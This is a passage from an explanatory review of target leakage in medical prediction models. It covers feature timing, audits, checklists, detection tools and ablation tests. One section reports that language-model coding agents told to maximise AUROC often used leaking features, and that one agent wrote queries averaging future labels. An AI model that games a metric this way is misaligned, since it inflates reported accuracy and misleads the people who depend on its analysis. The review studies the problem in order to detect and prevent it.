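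Removing every feature that involves a clinician can therefore weaken a model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on answers to an American health survey to recognise people who had had a heart attack. Cutting the 37 features to the 15 that people could report without a clinician's involvement lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. This drop is modest, and some of it may come from losing ordinary medical history rather than clinicians' judgments.

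How useful that information is depends on the user. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 will meet the criteria for sepsis within a day. Doctors have already ordered antibiotics for 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. One model flags everyone with an antibiotic order. The other ignores orders and flags 100 patients by their vital signs. Of these, 40 have an order, including 20 future sepsis cases, and 60 have no order, including 5 future cases.

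| | Model using orders | Model using vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Cases flagged among patients without an order | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| AUROC, patients without an order | 0.50 | 0.72 |

A manager deciding how many closely monitored beds to keep free should choose the model that uses orders, because it finds more of the patients who will need a bed. It does not matter that their doctors already know about them. A doctor looking for missed cases should choose the model without orders, although its overall AUROC is much lower.

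The bed manager also wants a forecast of what will happen under the care patients are receiving. For other users, a forecast that depends on current care is a limitation. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* notes that treatment changes the outcome being predicted, as when early antibiotics prevent a death. A low predicted risk for a treated patient does not show that the patient would have been safe without treatment.

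### A blood-pressure drug and the missing diagnosis

Ye and colleagues built their hypertension model to find people early enough to prevent the disease, and the drug columns defeated that purpose. The same columns would be legitimate if a health authority wanted to complete its register of people with hypertension, because some doctors treat the condition without entering a code.

A blood-pressure drug is a legitimate feature for updating the register, and probably one of the best available. The staff who maintain the register have never seen the patients and are trying to recover what the prescribing doctor knew. The model applies to everyone without a diagnosis code, including people who have taken the tablets for years. The register needs updating only once or twice a year, so update frequency isn't a problem.

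The usual evaluation would be misleading, however. Suppose 100 people without a hypertension code take lisinopril, and a review of their charts would show that 70 have hypertension. If the label is the code, all 100 count as negatives, so flagging them lowers the model's precision, and the 70 people the register most needs appear as errors. The authority needs doctors to check a sample of charts, and should also compare the model with a simple rule that lists everyone who takes a blood-pressure drug and has no code.

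Neither the model nor the rule will find many people with undiagnosed hypertension, because those people do not take the drug. A search for them should use information such as past blood-pressure readings and exclude people who already receive treatment.

*CardioMeta* (2026), which describes a model for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, separates the different tasks. Its developers found that every algorithm improved substantially when they included current diagnostic measurements. They interpret that result as a measure of how well a model identifies documented disease, and do not use it as their main evidence. They also recommend that papers report whether diagnostic thresholds, medication indicators or disease-history fields appear in both the label and the inputs.

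### A palliative care order in triage and in hospital comparisons

A palliative care order has a time stamp, unlike the billing code that caused leakage in the MIMIC studies. A model that runs at hour 24 to estimate the risk of death can therefore use an order entered at hour 10.

If the hospital uses the estimate to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, a patient with the order may rise to the top of the list, even though the patient and the doctors may already have decided against intensive care. If the hospital uses the estimate to prompt a conversation about the patient's wishes, that conversation has probably already taken place.

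Deleting the palliative care order from the triage model's inputs is only part of the remedy, because the remaining features may still identify the patients who have one, and those patients would count as easy correct predictions. The hospital should also decide whether the model applies to them at all. It should base that decision on each patient's plan of care and not just on the order, because palliative care can accompany treatment meant to prolong life. The same order would be a sensible input to a forecast of how many hospice places the hospital will need next week.

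Comparing hospitals is a different task because it happens after every patient has left. By then, analysts have every order and do not have to anticipate any doctor's judgment. They estimate how many deaths to expect from the patients' condition, then divide the observed deaths by that number. A ratio above 1 suggests that more patients died than expected.

Whether the palliative care order is legitimate here depends on when staff placed it, even though the argument from availability implies that it is. Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients who are equally ill on arrival, and a model based only on condition at arrival predicts 70 deaths at each. A model that also includes palliative care orders from any point in the stay predicts a 60% risk of death for patients with an order and 3% for the others.

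| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a palliative care order | 40 | 100 |
| Observed deaths | 53 | 87 |
| Expected deaths, condition at arrival | 70 | 70 |
| Ratio, condition at arrival | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Expected deaths, with orders included | 53 | 87 |
| Ratio, with orders included | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Including the orders in the model removes the difference between the hospitals. If more of Y's patients received palliative care because poor care had made them deteriorate, the model has raised Y's expected mortality because of the hospital's own poor care. The table cannot show whether this happened, and a comparison that includes the orders could not detect it.

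Leaving out all palliative care information would also distort the comparison between hospitals, because a hospital that admits many people who had already chosen comfort care will have more deaths. Analysts can legitimately include an order that predates admission, since it describes the patient. They should leave out an order placed on the fifth day, even though they have it when they run the model, because it partly reflects the hospital's care.

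### An antibiotic order in a bedside alert

A sepsis alert for a bedside doctor has to improve on what the doctor already knows. Kamran and colleagues warn that late alerts may also add to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings when there are too many.

In their data, staff had placed a telltale order before the patient met the criteria in about 85% of the sepsis cases. In the other 573 stays, they had placed none by then, and 228 of these stays had no such order on record at any time. A warning before the first order could still benefit the 85%, but an alert that depends on the order cannot help any of these patients sooner.

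If the alert is restricted to patients without a current antibiotic order and the developers apply the same restriction to the training data, the column for current orders has the same value in every row, so the algorithm can learn nothing from it. But a course of antibiotics that ended weeks earlier is part of the patient's history. It does not depend on the present suspicion of infection and may be useful for predicting a new one.

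The antibiotic order may also affect the label. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of research on children's intensive care, advises researchers to test other label definitions, such as one that excludes antibiotics, when local practice helps determine the label. Without such a check, a model trained without the antibiotic column can still learn to predict which patients doctors will treat.

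The antibiotic order is a legitimate input for a model used by a nurse who coordinates sepsis care and has to check that patients receive the other recommended treatments on time. The nurse needs to know whom the doctors are already treating. A list of antibiotic orders may be enough without a model, so a developer would have to show that a prediction adds something, such as identifying which of these patients will get worse.

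### Kidney disease now or later

Tests of kidney function pose the same problem on a larger scale. Chronic kidney disease is an abnormality of the kidneys that lasts at least three months and affects health. Doctors assess it mainly by measuring creatinine and albumin, a protein that damaged kidneys let into the urine. These measurements can help to recognise the disease now or, if taken early enough, to predict who will develop it in five years.

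*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, published in October 2026, separates classification from early prediction in 169 studies from 2021 to 2026. The reviewers counted a study as predicting the future only if it had an identifiable starting time, used predictors from that time or earlier, and measured a later outcome over a definable period. Calling a model a "forecast" or using a neural network designed for sequences was not enough.

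| What the study did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classified present disease | 122 | 72.2% |
| Predicted new disease in people without it | 17 | 10.1% |
| Predicted progression in people with kidney disease | 24 | 14.2% |
| Combined present and future tasks | 5 | 3.0% |
| Had unclear timing | 1 | 0.6% |

Forty-six studies (27.2%) predicted the future at least in part. The choice of dataset often determined the task. Sixty studies used the same public table of 400 cases or a copy of it, and another 10 used other public benchmarks. All 70 classified present disease. A table with one row of measurements per patient, taken at about the time of diagnosis, can only be used to classify present disease, whatever the algorithm.

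The near-perfect scores came mainly from these classification studies, while models that predicted later disease generally scored lower. The reviewers did not pool the results because the studies used different outcomes and measures. They also did not treat a high score as proof of bias. An accurate classifier could, for example, find uncoded cases in laboratory records.

The counts depend on what the papers reported and on a search of one database, Scopus. The reviewers rated the risk of bias from predictors as unclear in 168 of the 169 studies, partly because the papers described the timing and availability of measurements poorly. The reviewers could usually tell whether a study dealt with present or future disease, but not whether every column met the time condition.

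*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) scores each study for direct, proxy and temporal leakage. Seven studies received the maximum score, and reported accuracy rose with the amount of leakage. Models without leaking features still reached accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5%. These accuracies do not necessarily measure how well the models forecast disease, even with creatinine removed. If the other features date from the same visit as the diagnosis, the model still recognises present disease, only from less direct evidence.

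The scoring also shows why a fixed list of forbidden columns does not work. A study that used hypertension, age, anaemia and diabetes received zero points. Another received the maximum for a set that included creatinine and albumin. Haemoglobin and the proportion of red cells in the blood were among its strongest features. Doctors use those two measurements to diagnose anaemia, which kidney disease can cause. Anaemia is a legitimate predictor if it was present years before the kidney disease, but a proxy if it results from the disease that the model is meant to detect.

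The heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues has the same difficulty. Its label was whether a doctor had ever told the person they had had a heart attack, and its data came from 442,067 people who answered the survey in 2022. With all 39 features, ten algorithms reached AUROCs of 0.891 to 0.893. The researchers then removed the features for a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a previous chest scan. Every AUROC fell by about 0.05, to between 0.840 and 0.844, and the AUPRC fell from about 0.42 to 0.26.

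Bin Tareaf and colleagues classify the two removed features as consequences of the diagnosis, which is reasonable for a model meant to screen people without known heart disease. But angina can also precede a heart attack by years, so an existing angina diagnosis would be a legitimate and probably valuable input to a model that predicts a first heart attack over the next decade. The remaining 0.84 does not measure how well a model would make that prediction, because the label describes people who had already survived a heart attack and knew about it.

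## Checking where each feature comes from and when it is known

No fixed list of forbidden columns is enough, so an analyst has to compare each column with the model's planned use. The analyst can do this before training anything, using the data extract, its documentation and help from people who know how staff fill in the records. This check doesn't use model scores, so an inflated AUROC cannot mislead the analyst, who may also find leaks too weak to change a score noticeably.

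### From the planned use to a verdict

The analyst first writes down the prediction time and the user. "Mortality prediction" is too vague to judge a column against. A specific enough version is "death in hospital, predicted 24 hours after admission, for the ward doctor who decides which patients a senior colleague should see." The analyst also checks how the training rows were chosen. Ghani, Walsh and Wang, in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, warn against choosing them by what happens to people later. For example, a table limited to patients who stayed at least three days leaves out everyone who died on the second day, and nobody knows at hour 24 who will stay that long.

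Next, the analyst traces each column to its source table and to the person or device that fills it in. The column's name is not enough to identify the source, because a hospital may record the same fact in several places. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* gives the example of medical procedures, which staff may enter in structured fields during the stay and which coders typically code after discharge. A column called "procedures" may be usable if it comes from the structured fields, but not from the codes.

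The source table usually shows when a value was stored, but a single laboratory test can have five times: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the validated result. The guide recommends using the result time for features. For computing an outcome, it recommends the collection time, because the blood reflects the patient's state when it was drawn.

Some entries have a date but no hour, as pharmacy orders often do. If staff place nearly all such orders in the morning, the analyst can assume a time of noon instead of the end of the day, which is more cautious. For a prediction at 3 p.m., the noon rule wrongly includes an order that a doctor enters at 5 p.m. that day, while the end-of-day rule excludes morning orders that the ward already had.

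An analyst cannot tell from storage times whether the outcome, or someone's response to it, could have changed a value, so this check needs a clinician. The analyst can ask whether the field would look different today if the patient were going to die tomorrow, and why. A difference that arises because the patient is sicker is the kind of signal the model needs. If the field would differ because staff already expect the death, whether to keep the column depends on who will use the model. The analyst should ask the same question about blanks, since a missing lactate result may mean that no doctor was worried.

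The analyst then keeps the column, lags it or drops it. Lagging means using an earlier value, or treating an entry as unavailable until staff would certainly have made it. Lagging can leave information missing. If an extract starts in 2014 and the table takes each patient's diagnoses from earlier admissions, patients admitted in 2014 appear to have no medical history.

Extracting and preparing hospital data can take a whole team up to three months, according to an estimate the guide cites, so few teams will want to audit hundreds of columns as well. A model may not need that many. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* describes a mortality model with 11 features that ranked patients nearly as well as one with 397. A team could discuss 11 columns one by one with a nurse. If an algorithm selected those columns, though, some of them may well be leaks.

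### Rebuilding the table as it stood at hour 24

Filtering by storage time works if the database stores each value once and never changes it. Laboratories correct results, however, and an extract often contains only the corrected value. To rebuild the table as it stood at time t, the builder needs every version of each item i, with its storage time s:

xᵢ(t) = the value in the version of item i with the latest s ≤ t

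Items with no version stored by t stay blank. As before, the builder filters first and computes features afterwards.

Patient C in the table of six patients had a highest lactate of 3.1 in the first 24 hours. Suppose the laboratory later found that the blood sample had stood too long before analysis, which raises lactate, and corrected the result.

| Sample | Drawn | Stored | Lactate (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
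| First | Hour 3 | Hour 5 | 2.4 |
| Second, as first reported | Hour 19 | Hour 21 | 3.1 |
| Second, corrected | Hour 19 | Hour 30 | 1.6 |
| Third | Hour 23 | Hour 25 | 1.9 |

At hour 24 the ward had 2.4 and 3.1. Builders who have only the final version of each result get different features.

| What the builder keeps | Values | Highest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions stored by hour 24 | 2.4, 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
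| Final values of samples drawn by hour 24 | 2.4, 1.6, 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Final values last modified by hour 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The corrected value of 1.6 describes the patient better, but a model trained on corrected results would receive uncorrected ones on the ward. The last row shows the effect of a time stamp that records the latest change to an entry, which the guide warns about. The correction moves the second sample to hour 30, so a result that doctors had at hour 21 disappears. If staff mainly recheck the results of patients who are getting worse, the gaps are related to the outcome. For a label computed from laboratory results, the corrected value is the right one, because nobody needs the label at hour 24.

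The guide also describes a test of the finished program, in which the builder runs it on each full admission, reruns it with the data cut off at each prediction time, such as every 24 hours, and compares the features. Differences between the two runs expose errors such as computing the highest lactate of the whole stay before filtering, faulty joins between tables, and careless date filters.

The test cannot expose a wrong time stamp, because both runs use the same one. To find such errors, the analyst has to read a random sample of admissions and look for impossible sequences, such as an entry from the intensive-care system before the patient reached intensive care. A few measurements dated outside the admission are normal, but a large number suggests that the extraction shifted the dates.

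### A sheet for eight columns

The invented sheet below is for the ward doctor's model, which predicts death in hospital 24 hours after admission.

| Column | Who or what fills it in | When it is stored | Could the outcome, or a response to it, change it? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Admissions desk | Hour 0 | No | Keep: known on arrival |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure | Monitor or nurse | Minutes to hours after the reading | Yes, through illness and treatment | Keep readings stored by hour 24: they show the patient's condition |
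| Highest lactate | Laboratory | About two hours after the sample, with later corrections | Illness changes the value; a doctor's worry decides whether it exists | Keep the version stored by hour 24, and review any column that marks missing results |
| Mobility score | Nurse, after the round | Up to several hours after the charted time of 08:00 | Yes, through illness | Lag to the end of the shift: the charted time is a default |
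| Ward | Bed-management system, which overwrites the last entry | At each transfer | Yes: dying patients may move to intensive care or a hospice unit | Lag: take the ward at hour 24 from the transfer log |
| Diagnosis codes | Coders | After discharge | Yes: coders know how the stay ended | Lag: use finished codes from earlier admissions |
| Palliative care order | Doctor | Immediately | Yes: staff often place it because they expect death | Drop: the doctor already knows, and the model may not suit these patients |
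| Vendor's deterioration score | Purchased software | Unknown | Unknown: the vendor does not list the inputs | Drop until the vendor documents it |

Leakage through the ward column is easy to miss because every patient has a ward from the first hour and the column's name is unrelated to the outcome. But in a finished extract, the column contains each patient's last ward.

An audit sheet goes out of date when someone rebuilds the extract. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, describe how the company zypl.ai turned its audit of public loan data into software. The program removes columns that a lender would not have on "day zero", such as the amount recovered after a default. It then runs eight automatic checks, and the developers tested each one on a reconstruction of the leak it is meant to catch. Loading also fails if the column names, number of rows or number of defaults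 differ from a stored record. The collection has nineteen datasets. The audit excluded others, including three used in a recent comparison of credit models. Checks of this kind catch leaks that somebody has already thought of, so a person still needs to trace each new column.

### Predictor timing in reporting checklists

Four documents include parts of this audit. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, tells authors to define each predictor and state how and when they measured it. PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such models, has reviewers consider whether every predictor is available when the model is meant to be used. *REFORMS* has authors justify that each feature is legitimate for the task. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets call for a similar argument about features, and for arguments that the other types of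 leakage are absent.

The wording matters because a predictor can be measured before its value is available. An author can truthfully answer the TRIPOD+AI item by reporting that nurses drew every lactate sample in the first 24 hours, even if the model uses results that arrived at hour 25. The PROBAST+AI question is closer to the no-time-machine requirement. A similar judgment led reviewers to rate 12 of 13 reports on catheter infections at high risk of bias because of their predictors. But reviewers can only judge what a paper reports, and in the review of kidney disease models they had to rate this risk as unclear for 168 of 169 studies.

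Few studies measure whether researchers follow these checklists and whether doing so prevents leakage. Of the ten studies in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, one reported following TRIPOD. Another, which predicted death among children with respiratory disease, defined no prediction time, so readers cannot tell which features would have been available when the prediction was made. Ten papers on one database give only a rough idea of wider practice.

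A study can follow a reporting guideline and still produce an unsound model, since the guideline isn't meant to prevent that. Ramadan and colleagues, for example, deliberately built models from discharge codes, followed TRIPOD+AI, and reported clearly what they had done. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) argues that checklists such as REFORMS and PROBAST+AI did not stop results affected by leakage from reaching the conclusions of meta-analyses. This is weak evidence against the checklists, because many of the affected papers probably predate them. A fairer test would compare papers that had a completed info sheet with similar papers that did not.

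### Software that reads the code

Programs that look for leakage in code check what an analyst does with a table, and most don't check where its columns came from. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) introduced a static analyser, which follows data through a program without running it. It looks for three forms of train-test contamination: test rows used in training, preparation steps applied to training and test rows together, and repeated use of one test set. The analyser was 92.9% accurate and found leakage in about 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks.

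Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the analyser into a popular code editor in *LeakageDetector 2.0* and made it suggest repairs. They tried the tool on 31 files and with three student volunteers, but did not measure the analyser's accuracy again.

Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained models to do the same job. They labelled 1,904 pieces of Python code, of which 115 (6%) contained one of the three faults. They trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on either 80% of the examples or a smaller set chosen for usefulness. They also gave a GPT model a definition of leakage and up to five examples of each kind of code. The table shows averages over five runs on the remaining 20%.

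| Method | Leaking code found | Flagged code that really leaked |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, all training examples | 64% | 83% |
| CodeBERT, selected examples | 70% | 86% |
| GPT, no examples | 38% | 6% |
| GPT, three examples of each kind | 52% | 19% |
| GPT, five examples of each kind | 66% | 10% |

Flagging code at random would also be right about 6% of the time, so without examples the GPT model did no better than chance. It belongs to an earlier generation, and current models would probably do much better. But the detectors look for only three faults, and Alturayeif and Hassine note that these leave out faults from data collection, such as a label that is a function of a feature. A program that loads the toddler autism data, splits it correctly and trains on the ten answers contains none of the three, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag it.

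Bao and colleagues built a checker that does look at where columns come from. Each source column has a value A, which is 1 if the column is available at prediction time and 0 if not. A feature computed from several columns takes the lowest of their values:

A(feature) = min A(source columns)

A score built from age (1), early lactate (1) and length of stay (0) therefore gets 0, and so does any computed feature with no declared sources. The checker made no errors on 90 test cases, including renamed and combined columns. A simpler filter that searched for suspicious column names caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but in none after the researchers renamed the columns, for example changing length of stay to "severity index".

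The perfect result shows only that the checker correctly processes the information it is given. The availability values could still be wrong, because a person has to assign them and clinical experts have not yet reviewed the ones used here. The checker also accepts a false declaration of a feature's sources unless another program extracts the sources from the code.

### Language models as reviewers and authors

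Assigning those availability values means reading column descriptions, which seems suited to a language model. There seems to be no published test in which a model reads a hospital's data dictionary, the document that defines each column, and the staff who fill in the columns check its answers. The closest result is a side experiment by Bao and colleagues, who gave a small language model 22 descriptions of modelling decisions. It agreed with their own answers about leakage on 19 of them (86%), which they don't consider good enough to replace the checker. The experiment had few cases and outside experts have not confirmed the answer key, so it is weak evidence about how stronger models would perform.

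The language-model agents described earlier, which write the analysis, avoided leaking columns once they had a prediction time, but Bao and colleagues had found that two older models followed instructions less reliably. The table shows how many of ten runs used a leaking feature.

| Instruction to the agent | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the AUROC | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 |
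| The same, with a warning that a checker will look for leakage | 5 | 0 |
| Maximise the AUROC, revising after the checker's feedback | 0 | 0 |

Even for the newer agents, the true leak rate could be as high as 31% given only ten clean runs. On this task, a simple program also removed the leak by deleting whatever the checker flagged and retraining the model, without any revision by the agent.

Agents can also create leaks that a stated prediction time does not prevent. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), researchers had the coding agent Grok 4.5 write features as database queries. Two of these averaged the labels of the past week. If a prediction falls on a Wednesday and the query covers the whole week, the average includes labels from Thursday onwards. The researchers found the leak by reading the agent's log and asking the agent to check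 its work, then excluded both features from their results. Averaging only complete earlier weeks would also have fixed it.

*SemPipes* (2026) reports that two other pipeline-writing systems, AIDE and CatDB, tend to reproduce leaks common in code on the competition site Kaggle. It gives three examples for each system from a brief inspection, which is too few to estimate a rate. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* argues that people cannot review code as fast as language models write it, so the software library should refuse leaking operations when the program runs. This works for errors the library can detect, such as fitting on test rows, but the library cannot recognise a discharge code as a leak unless someone has recorded that coders assign it after discharge.

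### Overwritten fields and undocumented scores

An audit can recover a field's original value only if the database has kept it. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how one overwritten field in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials, affected predictions of whether a late-stage cancer trial would finish or stop early. When researchers register a trial, the enrolment field contains the number of patients they plan to recruit. In the final record, it contains the number actually recruited, which for a stopped trial is the number enrolled before it stopped. The registry keeps every posted version of each record, so Fezzi could recover the original figures and compare them with the final ones for about 675 trials, 166 of which had stopped.

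| What ranks the trials | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
| Actual divided by planned enrolment | 0.755 |
| Boosted trees, current record | 0.716 |
| Boosted trees, with planned enrolment instead | 0.566 |

The boosted trees learned mostly from the number of patients recruited, which nobody knew when the trial began. The stopped trials had typically recruited about half of their planned patients.

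Fezzi also gave the records to four language models, without the enrolment field, and found almost no difference between the current and original versions. The other edits may therefore be harmless. But these models could identify many of the trials from their design alone and may have memorized their outcomes, in which case any remaining leakage would have affected their predictions less. Retraining the boosted trees on every field as first registered would be a stronger test.

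Hospital data rarely allow this repair. Most EHR systems do not keep a full history of changes, according to the guide, and extracts seldom include the history that exists. Ramadan and colleagues note this of MIMIC's diagnosis codes. Without old versions, the analyst can ask staff how often an entry changes. Laboratories usually update results within minutes or hours, whereas a home address may change after years. A hospital that plans to build a model can also start saving dated copies of the relevant tables now.

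Purchased scores are even harder to check. According to the guide, hospital software may calculate a score and display it without storing it, so engineers recalculate it during extraction. A column called "deterioration score at hour 24" may then contain a number that no doctor saw, computed with corrected results or a later version of the formula. Logging the live score would solve the timing problem for future patients, but the hospital would still need the vendor's list of inputs to find out whether the score depends on antibiotic orders.

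## Testing a trained model for leakage

A hospital that cannot get a list of a purchased score's inputs can still test its performance. *Leakage in data mining* proposed detection methods for a similar situation, in which modellers have no control over how others collected the data. In such tests, the analyst changes the columns, labels, dates or patients and measures the effect on the AUROC.

### Comparison with simpler models

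The quickest test is to compare the model's AUROC with those of other models for the same outcome. The models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on diagnosis codes alone reached 0.976 for death in hospital, while the median across prediction studies on open intensive-care databases was 0.840. A gap that large is a good reason to check the input columns for leakage. This test can miss leakage, though, because many published studies also used codes from the same admission, so a new model with the same leak would have a similar AUROC.

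Ghani and colleagues note that a column identical to the label is easy to spot because the model's predictions become perfect, whereas an approximate copy raises performance more subtly. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured some of these subtler effects on eight datasets with three algorithms. In one experiment, Sharma added a column of random categories with about five rows each and replaced each category with its average label, computed from the whole table before the split. The column carried no real information, but it raised the AUROC by 0.024 on average, and few readers would question an AUROC of 0.82 where 0.80 was correct. With logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 when each category had about two rows and 0.006 when it had fifty. Rescaling the columns using the whole table before the split, which does not involve the labels, changed almost nothing, and *Which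 Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports the same for 2,047 datasets.

A near-perfect score can also occur without leakage. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) chose ten genes whose activity in the blood separates patients with sepsis from healthy people. The AUROC was 1.000 in a second group of 53 people. The task was easy, since 12.5% of 2,000 randomly drawn sets of ten genes did just as well, and age and sex alone reached 0.884 in that group. When the team compared sepsis patients with intensive-care patients who had no infection, the AUROC was 0.730.

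Comparing a model with simple baselines on the same patients is more informative than comparing it with published figures. If the label was derived from a rule, the analyst can use that rule as the baseline. For a sepsis alert, the baseline can be a list of patients who already have an antibiotic order. If the alert does no better than the list, it may have learned little beyond which patients have such an order.

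### One column at a time

An analyst can find some leaks by scoring how well each column predicts the outcome on its own. Two commercial programs, Driverless AI and DataRobot, do this automatically. According to the documentation page *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, that program first trains a model on all the columns, then builds a simple model on each column that proved important. By default, it notifies the user when a single column reaches an AUROC of 0.8 and deletes the column above 0.999. DataRobot uses the normalised Gini score, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. It reports a moderate risk at 0.85 (an AUROC of about 0.93) and excludes the column from automatic modelling at 0.975 (about 0.99).

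These thresholds miss strong leaks. In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions, the palliative care code marks 60% of the deaths and 2% of the survivors. The code alone has an AUROC of 0.79, so neither program would report it. Even a code that marked every death and 2% of the survivors would reach only 0.99, so Driverless AI would notify the user but not delete the code. The thresholds also miss the ten autism questions because each answer alone agrees only moderately with the total.

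Lower thresholds would flag more legitimate columns. Suppose a blood test on arrival is positive in 60% of the patients who die and 2% of those who survive, the same rates as the palliative care code. A program that receives only the table must flag both columns or neither, because an association looks the same whether a column precedes the outcome or results from it. A program that tries to infer cause and effect needs time stamps or assumptions from outside the table to separate the blood test from the code.

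Categorical columns need other measures. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026), an audit of a public dataset on network attacks, calculates the share of rows whose value occurs under only one label. A column of unique patient numbers would score 100% even if it were harmless, because each number occurs only once. The audit therefore also trains a decision tree on the column alone and scores it on held-out rows, where numbers the tree has never seen don't help it. It also checks whether a column contains both "0" and "0.0". Both mean that the value is absent, but if each spelling occurs under only one label, the spelling reveals the label. This can happen when someone prepares the normal and attack records separately.

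### Importance rankings

Analysts can also rank the columns by how much the full model relies on them. Permutation importance, a common measure, is the drop in AUROC when one column's values are shuffled among the test patients. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found the leak in the hypertension model when they recognised the blood-pressure drugs near the top of such a ranking. A high rank alone does not show leakage, because every model has a top-ranked column.

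Rankings can miss leaks that duplicate one another. Suppose the 10,000 admissions also have a column for discharge to a hospice team that marks the same patients as the palliative care code. Removing either column and retraining leaves the AUROC at 0.87 because the other column supplies the same information. The AUROC falls to 0.70 only when the analyst removes both.

*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Dorais and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to score all the columns together. The team used integrated gradients, which moves the input step by step from a blank baseline to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part. Their models made predictions from labelled examples supplied with each new case. In five tasks from three databases, they added 20 leaking columns to the examples but not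 to the new cases, much as a discharge code is present in a data extract but not available on the ward.

| Database | Flagged columns that leaked | Leaking columns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| rel-event | 40% | 48% |
| rel-trial | 100% | 25% |
| rel-avito | None flagged | 0% |

The method was better at ranking leaks than at flagging them. When the team placed three leaks directly in the main table, the method ranked them above the other columns with an AUROC above 0.9 on all five tasks. Choosing a cutoff for the list was difficult, partly because several similar leaks split the credit.

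Deleting every column the method flagged also made predictions worse in one rel-event experiment. The leaks were in a linked table and had not reduced performance, but most of the flagged columns were legitimate, and deleting them all lowered macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.56. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity for one category, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories.) An analyst should use such a ranking to decide which columns to trace first, not which to delete.

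### Removing groups of columns

The analyst can avoid the problem of duplicates by removing a whole group of columns, such as all billing codes, and retraining the model on the same split. *Label leakage unmasked* did this with its three feature sets for autism.

Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli (2026), in *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*, studied ovarian cancer in 1,101 records from an American screening trial. Logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost trained on every numeric column all had AUROCs of 0.9999 or 1.0000. The researchers considered this implausible and searched the column names for administrative terms, which flagged fields such as exit status, age at exit and eligibility for each questionnaire. They then removed columns that recorded death or follow-up, eligibility, the administration of cases and controls,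 or anything staff had determined along with the outcome. They confirmed their choices with correlations, importance rankings and the columns' written descriptions.

After the audit, gradient boosting on all 36 biomarkers reached an AUROC of 0.71. The drop from 1.0 cannot be attributed to the leak alone, because the biomarker model lacks legitimate clinical and lifestyle information as well as the flagged columns. Retraining on every column except the flagged ones would have directly measured the effect of removing them.

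Another result suggests the audit may be incomplete. After the flagged columns were removed, a model using only the clinical and lifestyle group still scored 0.973. Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli attribute this to well-established risk factors. They may be right, but the score is nearly as high as those they rejected as implausible, so the columns in this group need the same scrutiny.

### When removing features lowers accuracy

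The main objection to ablation is that removing a feature can lower accuracy whether the feature leaked the label or was legitimately useful. For example, *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting, Multimodal Sensing* (Malet, Kong and Aragonés, 2026) describes models trained to recognise six conditions of a steam trap, a valve that drains water from steam pipes without letting the steam escape. The models identified conditions such as "failed open" from temperature and ultrasound readings at a factory in Barcelona. The labels came from engineering rules applied to the same kinds of readings.

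The team started with 117 candidate features. They first removed label fields, earlier predictions and the variables most closely tied to the rules, leaving 108. In a stricter version, they also removed temperature differences, measures of how often the valve cycles, and ratios, leaving 81.

| Features kept | Macro-F1, validation data | Macro-F1, test data |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
| 81 | 0.631 | 0.500 |

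If the removed features helped the model reconstruct the rules, the higher scores are inflated. But the temperature difference is also a physical sign of a fault, because steam flowing through a trap that is stuck open warms the pipe beyond it. Malet and colleagues conclude that their results cannot separate these explanations. They removed all 27 features together without testing the groups individually. Two of the six conditions were also reportedly missing from the test data, and the two scores may average different sets of conditions, so the calculation may account for some of the drop. Leakage may still inflate the 0.500 score, since the model may reconstruct part of the rules from the 81 remaining features.

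The same ambiguity arises in medicine. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* compared the AUROC for all test patients with the AUROC for those who had not received the treatment in question during the previous 48 hours. It was lower for the untreated group, typically by less than 0.05. The researchers think that leakage probably contributed, because some treatments leave clear marks in the record once they start. They also expect untreated patients to be harder to diagnose, which would lower the AUROC even without leakage.

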